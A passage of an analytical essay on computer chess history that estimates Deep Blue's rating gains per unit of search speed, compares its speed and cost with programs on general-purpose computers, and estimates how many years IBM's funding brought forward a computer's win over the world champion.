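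This estimate was very close to the 126 million positions per second at which Deep Blue won. The unrounded estimate is 97 million, and with it the same rule gives Deep Blue a 30-point lead over Kasparov at its 1997 speed, even nearer to the observed 60. The rule also fits the first match. At 50 to 100 million positions per second, Deep Blue should have been between 75 points behind Kasparov and level with him. The score implied a deficit of 120, which is well within the range of chance. Campbell told Horgan after that match that he had gone into it with "strong feelings" that the machine would be as good as Kasparov. Tan said the team's goal had been to play at around 2800.

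The estimate was accurate because it included 200 points for preparation, which were a guess. Without them, under the rule, Deep Blue would have equalled Kasparov at only 16 million positions per second and been 230 points ahead of him in 1997. By then, the reason for including them had also largely disappeared, because Kasparov could study only games by the machine's weaker predecessor before the match.

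A simpler reading is that each extra ply added fewer than 200 rating points, and that the allowance for preparation happened to cancel the error. The next table supports this. It shows the rating gap between each machine and Kasparov without the allowance for preparation, using the team's own estimates for the first two machines and the match scores for Deep Blue.

| Machine | Positions per second | Distance from Kasparov | Gain since Deep Thought by the rule | Actual gain |
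|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought | 700,000 | −350 | – | – |
| Deep Thought 2 | 3–5 million | −200 | 160–220 | 150 |
| Deep Blue, 1996 | 50–100 million | −120 | 480–550 | 230 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million | +60 | 580 | 410 |

The actual gain is below the rule's figure every time. In 1997 it works out to about 140 points per ply, and even some of that must have come from improvements other than speed, since each machine also had more chess knowledge than the one before.

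It is uncertain how many of the 410 points came from speed alone. Levy and Newborn estimated that an extra ply was worth only 50 to 70 points to Deep Blue, according to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. By that estimate, the faster search would account for 145 to 200 of the points. That may be too low, but in the Fritz experiment the twelfth ply also added fewer than 100 points, and Deep Blue searched to about that depth.

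### Could eight chips equal Kasparov?

The same 1995 paper contains a bolder claim based on the same rule. Hsu expected one new chip to be about as fast as all of Deep Thought 2, which was about 200 points weaker than Kasparov. Closing that gap would take one more ply, or six times the speed, so a single card with eight chips would be enough, even after some loss from dividing up the search. The team wrote that it was "conceivable" that such a card "could be right at Kasparov's level", if it was properly optimised and Kasparov was unprepared.

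The first chips were about half as fast as planned. But before the 1996 match the team tested a machine with 24 of them, and its combined peak of 38 to 48 million positions per second was at least as high as the planned card's. Campbell and colleagues report that in three short matches under tournament conditions, this machine beat the grandmaster Ilya Gurevich 1.5–0.5, drew 1–1 with Patrick Wolff and lost 0–2 to Joel Benjamin, whom the team then hired.

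The machine scored 2.5 points out of six against players well below Kasparov's level. If their ratings averaged about 2600, a machine as strong as Kasparov should have scored about 4.6 and would have scored 2.5 or less only about 3 percent of the time.

The team could fairly answer that the machine was not yet "properly optimized". Its software came from Deep Thought 2, and the corrected chips had only just arrived. A year later, a 24-chip machine with the redesigned chips beat grandmasters Larry Christiansen and Michael Rohde, each by 1.5–0.5. Optimisation evidently helped a great deal, but this machine had three times as many chips as the card in the claim, and it never played Kasparov.

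### Where the missing points went

Under the rule, more speed brings more depth, and more depth brings more strength. Deep Blue's team deliberately departed from the link between speed and depth. They gave up about two plies of full-width search to follow forcing lines much further, because strong players calculate such lines beyond the reach of any uniform search. Campbell and colleagues describe the full-width part as "insurance" against simple errors.

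The old rule fits much better when progress is measured by full-width depth instead of speed. Hsu put Deep Thought 2 at 11 plies, and Deep Blue reached 12.2. At 200 points per ply, the extra 1.2 plies are worth 240 points, and the machine gained about 260 on Kasparov. But this leaves almost nothing for the better evaluation function or for any improvement in the selective search, so the close agreement is probably a coincidence.

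Chess knowledge is the most likely explanation for much of the improvement between the two matches with Kasparov. Deep Blue became 1.3 to 2.5 times faster, which by the rule should add 25 to 105 rating points, but its results improved by about 180. Chance could produce a difference of that size between two six-game matches, but results from the 24-chip machines also support this explanation. The later machine had the same number of chips, each only about 25 percent faster, which should add at most 25 rating points by the rule. Yet the score against grandmasters rose from 42 percent to 75 percent. These scores also come from very few games, against different opponents, but the team had spent most of the intervening year on the evaluation function.

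Chess knowledge may also determine how much a machine gains from speed. Guid and Bratko had three programs, Crafty, Rybka and Shredder, search more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games to increasing depths. They found that how the returns from deeper search diminished depended partly on the quality of the evaluation function. If that holds for special-purpose machines, the builders could not have relied on a single figure for rating points gained per ply from Belle to Deep Blue.

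The rule also took no account of opponents adapting during a match. A version of Belle that lost the first ten games of a match played the next ten in exactly the same way. Kasparov lost the first game in 1996, then scored four points in the remaining five games. Tan told Horgan that Kasparov had discovered how strong the machine was and changed his style and strategy. He said Kasparov called the defeat the best thing that ever happened to him, because his original approach would have failed in later games. The Deep Blue team made few changes in response. Campbell said they were "very conservative" about changing the program during the match because they had no time to test a change thoroughly.

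In 1997 the team did adjust the machine between games, and Kasparov scored only 1.5 points from the five games after his opening win.

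## How far ahead of general-purpose computers were these machines?

Designing chess circuits took months or years, while ordinary computers kept getting faster. The effort made sense only if the finished machine was well ahead of the programs that could by then run on a supercomputer or a PC.

Few programmers published their speeds, so part of the comparison depends on memory. In 2011 a programmer called Don collected old figures in the forum thread *Nodes per second* (a node is a position). Hyatt remembered that Cray Blitz searched about 10,000 positions per second in 1983 and 160,000 in 1986, and peaked at about seven million around 1994, on a Cray T90 with 32 processors. In sources written closer to the time, Hsu and colleagues give 100,000 for 1986, and *Chess and supercomputers* (Hyatt and Nelson, 1990) gives about 200,000. In a later post Hyatt, signing as Bob, reported 500,000 on a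 Cray C90.

The table compares each chess machine with the fastest program on a large computer and with a program on a small one. Most of the small computers are PCs. The Fidelity was a home chess computer, but it ran its program on an ordinary microprocessor.

| Machine | Positions per second | Large computer | Lead in years | Small computer | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, 1978 | 5,000 | 3,600 (Chess 4.7) | 0.7–0.9 | – | – |
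| Belle, about 1980 | 160,000 | Almost 4,000 (Chess 4.8) | 8–11 | – | – |
| Hitech, 1986 | 120,000 | 100,000 (Cray Blitz) | 0.4–0.5 | 2,000 (Fidelity, about 1988) | 9–12 |
| Deep Thought, 1988 | 750,000 | 200,000 (Cray Blitz, 1990) | 3–4 | 2,000 (Fidelity, about 1988) | 13–17 |
| Deep Thought 2, 1995 | 3–5 million | 7 million (Cray Blitz, about 1994) | None | 30,000 (Crafty, about 1995) | 10–15 |
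| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million | 7 million (Cray Blitz, about 1994) | 6–8 | 15,000–170,000 (Chessmaster 5000, Fritz) | 14–26 |

To get the years, count how often the slower speed has to double to reach the faster one, and multiply by the time one doubling takes:

lead = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(faster speed / slower speed)

The final Belle was 40 times as fast as Chess 4.8, a gap of 5.3 doublings. General-purpose computers would take eight years to close it if their speed doubled every 18 months, and almost eleven if it doubled every 24. A popular history, also called *A short history of computer chess*, gives 180,000 positions per second for Belle and 5,000 for the supercomputers, a similar ratio of 36.

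Only the final Belle and Deep Blue were more than a few years ahead of the largest general-purpose computers. Hitech may have had no lead, because Hyatt's figure for Cray Blitz in 1986, 160,000 positions per second, is higher than Hitech's speed. Deep Thought 2 had fallen behind Cray Blitz by the end of its career, at least if Cray Blitz could sustain its peak speed. But a later table by Campbell and colleagues lists Deep Thought 2 at four to seven million positions per second, which would make the two about equal.

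The figures in some pairs are a few years apart, which changes the leads. The last figure for Cray Blitz is about three years older than Deep Blue's, so Deep Blue was probably only three to five years ahead of the large computers of 1997. Deep Thought's figure is two years older than Cray Blitz's, so Deep Thought's lead in 1988 was closer to five or six years.

### When the others caught up

The conversion into years is also a forecast, which later speeds can test. Chess 4.8 reached its speed by about 1980, so a large computer should have reached Belle's 160,000 positions per second between 1988 and 1991. According to Hyatt, Cray Blitz was that fast in 1986, and it was that fast by 1990 at the latest. A small computer should have matched Hitech's 120,000 between 1997 and 2000. Don's thread includes a report that Fritz, a commercial program, searched 170,000 positions per second on a 150 MHz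 Pentium PC early in 1996. Cray Blitz should have reached Deep Thought's 750,000 in 1993 or 1994, and by about 1994 it was nine times faster than that.

Ordinary computers therefore caught up at least as quickly as an 18-month doubling implies. The growth rates confirm this. Special-purpose machines went from Belle's 160,000 positions per second in 1981 to Deep Blue's 126 million in 1997, an increase of about 790 times, or one doubling every 20 months. The fastest programs on large computers gained about 1,900 times between Chess 4.7 in 1978 and Cray Blitz in 1994, or one doubling every 18 months. Even if Cray Blitz sustained only half its peak speed, the doubling time is 19 months.

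The chess machines did not get ahead by improving at a faster rate. They got ahead in three jumps:

- Belle became 32 times faster in about two years, when Condon and Thompson moved search control into hardware.
- ChipTest went from 50,000 positions per second in 1986 to at least 400,000 in 1987, when Hsu completed its search engine.
- Deep Blue was at least ten times as fast in February 1996 as Deep Thought 2 had been the year before, thanks to the new chip and the much larger number of chips.

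Chess machines gained little speed between the jumps, and for about six years after Belle's jump none was much faster than Belle. If the calculation starts instead from Belle's 5,000 positions per second in 1978, it includes the first jump, and the doubling time falls to about 16 months.

Each jump in speed came mainly from moving more of the work from software into hardware, which a team can do only once for any given part. After that, further gains depend on smaller transistors and more processors. Builders of general-purpose computers can use both of these too, and they have far more engineers to do it.

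### One chip against one processor

Deep Blue was about 740 times as fast as Fritz on its Pentium, but only a small part of this came from the design of the chess chip. One chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second at its peak, 12 to 15 times as many as Fritz. Using 480 chips at once made Deep Blue faster by a further factor of 50 to 63.

Comparisons with faster processors give a similar result. Cray Blitz searched seven million positions per second on 32 processors, or about 220,000 per processor. DarkThought, a program from the University of Karlsruhe, searched 200,000 positions per second in the middlegame in 1997 on a 500 MHz Alpha workstation, according to Game AI Forum's *Dark Thought*. A Deep Blue chip was 9 to 13 times as fast as either. That is a lead of about five to seven years, and the chip had taken more than three years to design.

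This advantage had been shrinking. One of Deep Thought's processors could search about 500,000 positions per second in 1988, so a single chess processor became only four or five times faster in nine years. Programs on small computers went from 2,000 positions per second to 170,000 in eight years. The comparison slightly overstates the small computers' progress, since the Fidelity's microprocessor was cheap even for 1988. Hsu also spent little time on making the new chip faster, because he considered its speed adequate.

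Hsu could also get more speed by adding chips. At least one IBM SP computer had over 4,000 processors, and Hsu calculates that attaching chess chips to all of them could produce a machine with more than a hundred times the raw speed of the 1997 Deep Blue. But going from 24 chips to 480 had already cut the efficiency of the parallel search to roughly a tenth, and a machine with 64,000 chips would presumably have wasted far more of its speed.

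### Four speeds on the same PC

The PC programs of 1996 and 1997, in the last row of the table, searched from 15,000 to 170,000 positions per second. Most of this difference comes from the programs. Chessmaster 5000, one of the leading programs of its day, searched 15,000 to 20,000, evidently because it did much more work at each position than Fritz did.

Even on the same computer, strong commercial programs searched at very different speeds. On a 3 GHz PC of the early 2000s, Deep Junior 7 searched about 1.5 million positions per second, Fritz 7 about 840,000, Deep Shredder about 600,000 and Chess Tiger 14 about 310,000. Deep Blue's speed advantage over Chess Tiger was therefore almost five times its advantage over Deep Junior, a difference of 3.4 to 4.5 years when the lead is expressed in years.

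Search speed also depends on the position. DarkThought's speed rose from 200,000 positions per second in the middlegame to over 650,000 in the endgame, where there are fewer pieces to move and evaluate.

Cray Blitz is the extreme case. Hyatt, writing as bob in *Cray Blitz*, explains that about 20,000 lines of the program were in assembly language, the processor's own instructions, which made it ten times faster. The rest relied on operations over long arrays of numbers, at which a Cray excels. On a 1995 PC the same program searched about 100 positions per second, and by that measure a Cray T90 was 70,000 times as fast as a PC. But Hyatt also wrote Crafty for ordinary processors, and it searched 30,000 positions per second on a PC of the same year. When each computer ran the program that suited it, the Cray was only about 230 times as fast.

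The chess machines' leads over general-purpose computers depend on how well other programmers had fitted their programs to their computers. Some of the progress the table shows for ordinary computers came from better programming.

### 2,000 instructions or 40,000?

Counting instructions measures the work behind each position, but the published estimates differ widely. Deep Blue's builders published an estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 instructions for the chip's work on one position in 1995, and one of up to 40,000 in 1999.

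Hsu and colleagues wrote in 1995 that a general-purpose computer would need at least one trillion operations per second to match a machine that searched a billion positions per second. Hsu's estimate for the real Deep Blue, which searched 200 million positions per second, is eight trillion. By these estimates, the finished machine had a fifth of the planned speed but up to eight times the planned computing power.

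Actual programs provide a check. The first two rows below use speeds from Don's thread for computers whose instruction rate is also known. The Pentium rows assume two instructions per clock cycle, the processor's maximum, so the true numbers are lower.

| Program and computer | Instructions per second | Positions per second | Instructions per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz, 1976 | 1.3 million | 100 | 13,000 |
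| Chess 4.8, Cyber 176 | 18 million | Almost 4,000 | About 4,500 |
| Crafty, 133 MHz Pentium | Up to 266 million | 30,000 | Up to 8,900 |
| Fritz, 150 MHz Pentium | Up to 300 million | 170,000 | Up to 1,800 |

The 1995 estimate is therefore close to what real programs used, but the 1999 estimate is several times higher than what any of them used.

Deep Blue's lead over a PC depends heavily on which estimate is used. At 126 million positions per second, Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer executing 250 to 380 billion instructions per second by the 1995 estimate, or five trillion by the 1999 estimate. A 150 MHz Pentium could execute at most 300 million. Deep Blue was therefore 15 to 21 years ahead by the 1995 estimate and 21 to 28 years ahead by the 1999 estimate.

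Comparing the chip with a simulation of it gives an even larger number. While designing the chip, Hsu simulated its circuits on a workstation to find mistakes. *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC* (1995) mentions that the simulated chip searched about one position per second. The real chip was about two million times faster. This ratio overstates the chip's advantage, because a simulator has to reproduce the signals inside the circuits, while a chess program only has to find a good move. The figure of 40,000 instructions also overstates it, though by less, because it measures the work needed to imitate the chip.

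### Hong Kong, May 1995

Only one of the team's computers had enough memory for the simulation, and Deep Thought 2 needed that computer to play. Hsu writes that the chess machine was therefore off for most of the six months before the world computer championship in Hong Kong.

The chess column *02 June 1995* (1995) lists 14 programs that ran on PCs with 90 MHz Pentium processors, among them Fritz 3. If Fritz's speed was proportional to the processor's clock rate, it searched about 100,000 positions per second, and Deep Thought 2, which played under the name Deep Blue Prototype, was 30 to 50 times as fast. Hsu put Deep Thought 2's chance of winning the five-round tournament at around 50 percent, and that of most other entrants at about 4 percent each. It had beaten Fritz soundly in test games, and before the last round, in which it was to play Fritz, he thought its chance had risen to about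 90 percent.

Fritz's team had prepared an unusual order of moves. In the normal line, Black develops a bishop to g7 and later advances a pawn to f4. Fritz advanced the pawn first. Deep Thought 2's database of games included the position and the assessment that White should not castle there, but the program that compiled the machine's opening moves from the database had stopped just after the pawn's advance. Deep Thought 2 therefore had to calculate its own move, and it castled.

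Deep Thought 2 castled, which allowed Fritz at least a draw by repetition. Its chess processors couldn't detect repeated positions, and Hsu estimates that this made its search four plies shallower wherever repetition mattered. He believes it would otherwise have found the draw and avoided castling. The same flaw had already led it to force a rook exchange that allowed a repetition against WChess, another PC program.

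Deep Thought 2 then found a pawn move that Hsu thought might have held the position, but the telephone connection to the machine failed at that moment. After a restart, the machine did not have enough time to find the move again. It played a different one that let Black's queen into the attack, and lost.

According to Game AI Forum's *8th World Computer Chess Championship*, Fritz and Star Socrates tied for first with four points out of five, and Fritz won the playoff. Deep Blue Prototype came third with 3.5 points, and Hitech, by then ten years old, came eighth with three.

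Being 30 to 50 times faster is worth about two plies. At the builders' 200 rating points per ply, Deep Thought 2 should have scored at least 90 percent against a program that was otherwise its equal. If half the points it dropped came from draws, it would have lost a single game to Fritz about once in 20. Over five games against such opponents, it would have scored 3.5 or less in about one tournament out of ten. Bad luck is therefore enough to explain the result, but a smaller advantage than the speeds suggest would explain it at least as well. Hsu called the damage from repetitions, a weakness no earlier opponent had exploited, "a testimony to how far the other programs have advanced".

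Because of the upset, the Deep Blue team took opening preparation much more seriously, and Hsu put a repetition detector on the 1997 chip.

### More depth from fewer positions

A program can also search deeper by skipping more positions, which a count of positions per second does not measure. DarkThought did this with a method called null-move pruning, according to Game AI Forum.

A null move is a skipped turn. Deep Blue used it to detect threats, but DarkThought used it to discard lines. Suppose Black has just left a rook undefended. Before the program tries any of White's moves, it lets White pass and searches Black's replies, usually two plies less deeply than normal. If White is still far ahead after giving Black a free move, an actual move would almost certainly keep White ahead too, so the program abandons the line. With six times as many positions at each ply, a search two plies shallower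 takes a thirty-sixth of the work. The method fails in positions where passing would be better than any available move, which occur mostly in endgames with few pieces.

Deep Blue's builders knew of this pruning method, and Campbell had tested it in the late 1980s. He and his colleagues write that early research did not give them enough evidence to build it into the hardware. The chip had an unused connection for external circuits that would have supported it. By 2001 the builders thought the method might have improved Deep Blue's search significantly.

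With null moves and several related methods, the best PC programs of the late 1990s searched only two or three times as many positions for each extra ply, compared with six times as many for a full-width machine like Belle. Doubling the speed of these programs added 0.6 to 1 ply, compared with 0.4 for a machine like Belle, so each new generation of processors gave them roughly twice as much extra depth as it would have given a full-width program.

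Chessmaster 5000 shows how much this changes the comparison. In three minutes it searched at most about 3.6 million positions, while Deep Blue searched about 23 billion. If each extra ply takes six times the work, that difference is worth almost five plies. Deep Blue averaged 12.2 plies, so Chessmaster should have reached seven or eight, but it reached 11 or 12. Its plies were worth less than Deep Blue's because it skipped lines that Deep Blue searched and did not follow forcing moves nearly as far. Even so, the 6,000-fold difference in positions searched overstates how far behind it was at chess.

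Hsu won ten games with a slowed-down chip against two of the best PC programs, which suggests the opposite. But those were 1997 programs, and PC programmers kept improving their software after IBM's team had stopped.

Search speeds on ordinary computers grew at about the usual rate over the next decade. In 2002 Deep Fritz searched 3.5 million positions per second on a computer with eight 900 MHz processors, according to a message from its publisher quoted by Vinvin in *Which CPUs was used against Kramnik in 2002*. The Fandom chess wiki's article on Deep Blue reports that Deep Fritz reached eight million by the end of 2006 on a PC with two Core 2 Duo processors. That figure is plausible, since *Chess: Computer v. Human*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, reports a measured speed of 4.45 million on a home PC with one such processor.

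Deep Fritz searched eight million positions per second on a PC, a sixteenth of Deep Blue's speed. If PC speeds doubled every 18 to 24 months, a PC would have matched Deep Blue's speed in about 2012 to 2014. But Deep Fritz already searched deeper than Deep Blue, averaging 17 to 18 plies in the middlegame, and that was enough to beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in December 2006. Chess programs running on ordinary laptops and phones, without chess circuits, are now far stronger than any human player.

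## How much did funding and dedicated engineers bring the date forward?

Deep Fritz beat the world champion on a PC in December 2006, nine and a half years after Deep Blue's win. Without Deep Blue, a program on an ordinary computer would probably have been the first to win such a match. But IBM's project may have brought the date forward by less than nine and a half years, because programs on ordinary computers had come close before 2006.

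### From $500 to $5 million

| Machine | Builders | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Belle | Condon and Thompson | $17,000 |
| ChipTest | Four graduate students | $500–1,000 in parts |
| Deep Thought | The same four students | About $5,000 in seed money |
| Deep Blue | Three to six people at IBM | About $5 million |

The Computer History Museum calls Belle a "$17,000 chess machine" and notes that in 1982 it beat Cray Blitz, which ran on a $10 million supercomputer. Based on Hyatt's figure for Cray Blitz's speed in 1983, Belle searched 16 times as fast on hardware that cost about a six-hundredth as much. But the $10 million was not all spent on chess, because such supercomputers were also used for other work.

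The $17,000 can hardly include salaries. Hsu told the Computer History Museum that Condon and Thompson built Belle in six months. Even if it took only that long, half a year's pay for two researchers was probably more than the cost of the parts.

Hsu recalls that Hitech's builders needed several years to get their chips working. He says the design used about 80 chips, with 64 for the squares and the rest for castling and similar moves. He calls it "a very expensive proposition" but gives no price. Hsu was a rival of Hitech's builders, but his own machine did the same job with one chip.

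ChipTest had no budget. Hsu and colleagues scrounged parts from other projects. They estimated that the machine cost $500 to $1,000, including a unit cost for the chips that DARPA paid MOSIS to make. Times Higher Education's *King toppled by knights in the quest for computing holy grail* puts the budget at nothing in principle and $500 in practice. After ChipTest won the 1987 championship, Hsu's adviser, H. T. Kung, provided about $5,000 for Deep Thought.

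These sums are small because other people paid for nearly everything else. The students already had workstations and access to a chip manufacturer, and nobody charged the project for their time, so a company starting from nothing could not have built Deep Thought for $5,000.

At IBM, the team's time became the main expense. Chabris counts almost 25 person-years of development there by February 1996, an average of about four people since late 1989. Three people did most of the technical work. The large computer that controlled the chips in the first match cost $2.5 million. Joel Benjamin worked full-time for two months before that match, and two other grandmasters helped part-time. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) describes a six-person team for the rematch.

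*Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later* (Alterio, 2007) reports that beating Kasparov cost IBM about $5 million, but doesn't list what that covers. The figure looks low. Assuming a person-year cost IBM $150,000 with overheads, 25 person-years come to $3.75 million. Adding the computer brings the total to $6.25 million, before the cost of making chips and another year of work for the rematch. IBM may have left out the computer, which it could reuse. Either way, the total was in the millions of dollars, roughly a thousand times Deep Thought's seed money.

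### Why did IBM pay?

IBM hired three of Deep Thought's builders in 1989 to develop a computer that would beat Kasparov, according to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell recalls that the company had noticed what the students achieved on a "shoestring budget". IBM wanted to know whether the best players had some ability that computers would not match for the foreseeable future. The students thought a win was a few years away, while other researchers thought it would take decades.

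By 1996 IBM gave a more practical reason for working on chess. Tan told Horgan that it was one of several projects for learning how to solve complex problems with many processors at once, and that IBM would stop when it could learn nothing more about this from chess. Hsu later agreed that the general design, an ordinary computer controlling special chips, could be useful elsewhere. But he thought it suited only specialised applications, and the chess chip was useful only for chess.

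The publicity was worth far more than the machine cost. The Association for Computing Machinery, which sponsored the 1996 match, estimated that it received free coverage in the United States worth more than $125 million in advertising. For the rematch, IBM put up the prize money itself, $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser. Hoekenga reports IBM's estimate that its campaign produced three billion "impressions", each one a person seeing or hearing about Deep Blue once. Both organisations had an interest in producing high estimates.

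IBM could not have counted on this when it hired the team. Chabris writes that even the 1996 match attracted surprisingly little attention until Deep Blue won the first game. By then, IBM had paid for more than six years of work on a machine that was several years late, and the machine's prototype had just lost to a PC program. He reports that the project came "perilously close to cancellation" more than once. Hsu recalls that getting the large computer took some effort for the first match and very little for the second.

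IBM also stopped as soon as it had won. It declined Kasparov's request for another match, and Campbell says the team felt it had achieved its goal.

### One designer and one chip

Most of the 25 person-years could not be spent on the new chip, the part of the project that took longest. Hsu designed it largely alone while Campbell and Hoane improved Deep Thought 2, and the team could not complete the machine until he finished.

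Testing the design also slowed Hsu, because he had to simulate it in software, which he recalled as 1,000 or perhaps a million times slower than running a chip. In 2005 he said he would now start with a programmable chip, which would run at most 10 to 100 times slower than a finished one and reveal mistakes much sooner.

More designers could have helped, because the chip had three fairly separate parts. One engineer could have worked on the evaluation function, which Hsu and colleagues call by far the biggest part, while another adapted the move generator. If this had cut a year and a half from the design, the first chips would have arrived in March 1994 instead of September 1995. With the same 20 months from first chips to victory, Deep Blue would have won in late 1995.

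Extra designers probably couldn't have gained much more than that. Engineers who divide the design of a chip also have to agree on how the parts fit together. And the team learned from several years of games with Deep Thought 2 what knowledge the new chip needed, so an earlier chip might have been worse.

### Would more money have won sooner?

After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, Tan and Campbell both told Horgan that a project with more resources could have won. Tan said the team had not used IBM's larger, 128-processor computer because doing so would have stopped all other research in the building. He said the aim was only to reach Kasparov's level.

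Campbell said, "I think we could have done it" with ten grandmasters for two years, the biggest machines and "hundreds of millions of dollars".

The team won 15 months after its defeat, and Alterio put the cost of the whole project at about $5 million. Campbell, though, was talking about the match just played, and using money to win by February 1996 would have been harder than winning later. His sum also comes from a remark in an interview rather than a budget.

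Tan's larger computer would probably have been the less useful purchase. Deep Blue's parallel search was so inefficient that the $2.5 million computer and all the chips beyond the first 24 added less than one ply to its search depth. That extra depth could still decide a close match, but further processors would have added even less.

Hiring grandmasters was a better investment. Benjamin's practice games before the first match revealed more ways to improve the program than the team had time to implement. If IBM had hired him two years earlier, he could have looked for gaps in Deep Thought 2 while Hsu could still change the chip. Ten grandmasters might have been too many, since Chabris thought the already overworked team could not have coordinated many more assistants.

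Spending more on chip designers and a grandmaster in 1991 might have brought Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov forward by one to two years. In January 1996, more money would have made little difference, because the corrected chips had only just arrived and Hoane was still rewriting the main routines four days before the February match.

### When would an ordinary computer have won?

After 1997, champions played several long matches at slow time controls against programs without chess chips. Kramnik took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, but Kasparov was still the highest-rated player in 2003.

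| Match | Program's computer | Score, human–program |
|---|---|---|
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, October 2002 | Eight 900 MHz processors | 4–4 |
| Kasparov–Deep Junior, early 2003 | PC-class | 3–3 |
| Kasparov–X3D Fritz, November 2003 | PC-class | 2–2 |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, December 2006 | PC with two Core 2 Duo processors | 2–4 |

In 2005 Hsu said that neither Kasparov nor Kramnik could beat a PC-class machine, and that beating Kasparov might not require anything as complicated as Deep Blue.

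In the three matches of 2002 and 2003, the humans and the programs each won four games and drew ten, so each side scored nine points. We would expect this result from equal opponents, but with only 18 games, the programs could have been about 110 rating points stronger or weaker than the humans.

If two equal opponents draw as often as these did, each has about a 38 percent chance of winning a six-game match outright. At those odds, there was a 76 percent chance that at least one program would win in the three matches, so the programs were a little unlucky not to win until 2006.

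| First win by an ordinary computer | Years after Deep Blue |
|---|---|
| October 2002 | 5.4 |
| November 2003 | 6.5 |
| December 2006 | 9.6 |

A win before 2002 was possible but unlikely. If programs were gaining 45 rating points a year, the long-run rate Berliner had measured, they were about 90 points behind the champion in October 2000. At that gap, a program would have won a six-game match about one time in ten.

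The best single estimate from these matches is that Deep Blue brought the result forward by about six years, but there are several reasons to doubt that figure.

Deep Blue won by a single point. Chabris (2002), in *A Match for All Seasons*, writes that many people regarded the result as a fluke, and Campbell himself had expected a draw and a likely rematch. If the match had been drawn and IBM had won a rematch a year later, the project would have gained five years instead of six. It may be fairer to compare the dates when each kind of machine became the champion's equal. Deep Blue scored 5.5 points out of 12 over its two matches, which puts it only about 30 rating points below the champion. Ordinary programs reached about the same level in 2002 and 2003, so this comparison also gives five to seven years.

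Kasparov's mistakes against Deep Blue should not shift the estimate much in either direction, because human mistakes also helped the programs that played Kramnik. Schaeffer and Plaat report that shortly before the match Kasparov had scored 8.5 points out of 11 at Linares against the world's best players, and that his rating had reached a record 2820. But he played badly during the match, resigning a game he might have drawn and losing the last in 19 moves. In 2002 Kramnik took an early lead, then lost one game through what Chabris calls a "horrendous blunder" and resigned another that he could have drawn. In 2006 he overlooked a checkmate in one move.

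Kramnik could practise against a copy of Deep Fritz for months before the 2002 match, whereas Kasparov had seen no games by the 1997 version of Deep Blue. Deep Fritz might have won if Kramnik had played under Kasparov's conditions, but experts still considered the human the stronger player after that match.

The hardest objection to answer is that Deep Blue's win reduced the incentive for anyone else to beat a champion. Fritz and Junior were written for sale to chess players, and after 1997 their programmers could no longer be the first to do it. Without Deep Blue, that distinction and the Fredkin Prize would still have been available, and a computer company might have paid a great deal for the publicity. The hardware already existed. Cray Blitz had reached seven million positions per second in about 1994, twice the speed at which Deep Fritz drew with Kramnik. Supercomputers of the late 1990s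 lacked only a program as good as Deep Fritz. A sponsor who hired its programmers, or others like them, might have had a win by about 2000.

Deep Blue's fame may also have made it easier to find sponsors for the later matches. Without that fame, ordinary programs might have become strong enough by 2002 but had no champion to play. The case that they needed Deep Blue's technology is weaker, because their main advantage in search came from null-move pruning, which Deep Blue did not use.

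Allowing for all this, funding and dedicated engineers probably brought the date forward by three to nine and a half years, with about six still the most likely figure. This took IBM roughly 30 person-years of work by the rematch, if the team kept its average size or grew a little.

### What the speed of ordinary computers would have predicted

Suppose a forecaster in 1995 had accepted the builders' estimate that matching Kasparov required 150 million positions per second, and had assumed that ordinary computers would double in speed every 18 to 24 months. A PC program like Fritz searched about 100,000 positions per second and needed 10.6 doublings, so the forecaster would have expected a PC to match Kasparov between 2011 and 2016. Cray Blitz, a supercomputer program, needed 4.4 doublings from its speed in about 1994, which gives 2001 to 2003.

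The PC forecast was too late by four to ten years, because programmers learned to make programs play better at a given search speed. Deep Fritz drew with Kramnik at 3.5 million positions per second and beat him at eight million, about a nineteenth of the 150 million that the forecast required. The supercomputer forecast matches the date when ordinary programs drew level with the champions, but only by luck, since those programs were far slower than that.

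Neither calculation gives a date of 1997. To predict that date, a forecaster had to know that a company was paying a few people to design a chess chip and connect hundreds of them, and had to guess whether it would keep paying. If IBM had cancelled the project in 1993, the first win would probably have come in about 2003 instead of the late 1990s, even though ordinary computers would have been just as fast.
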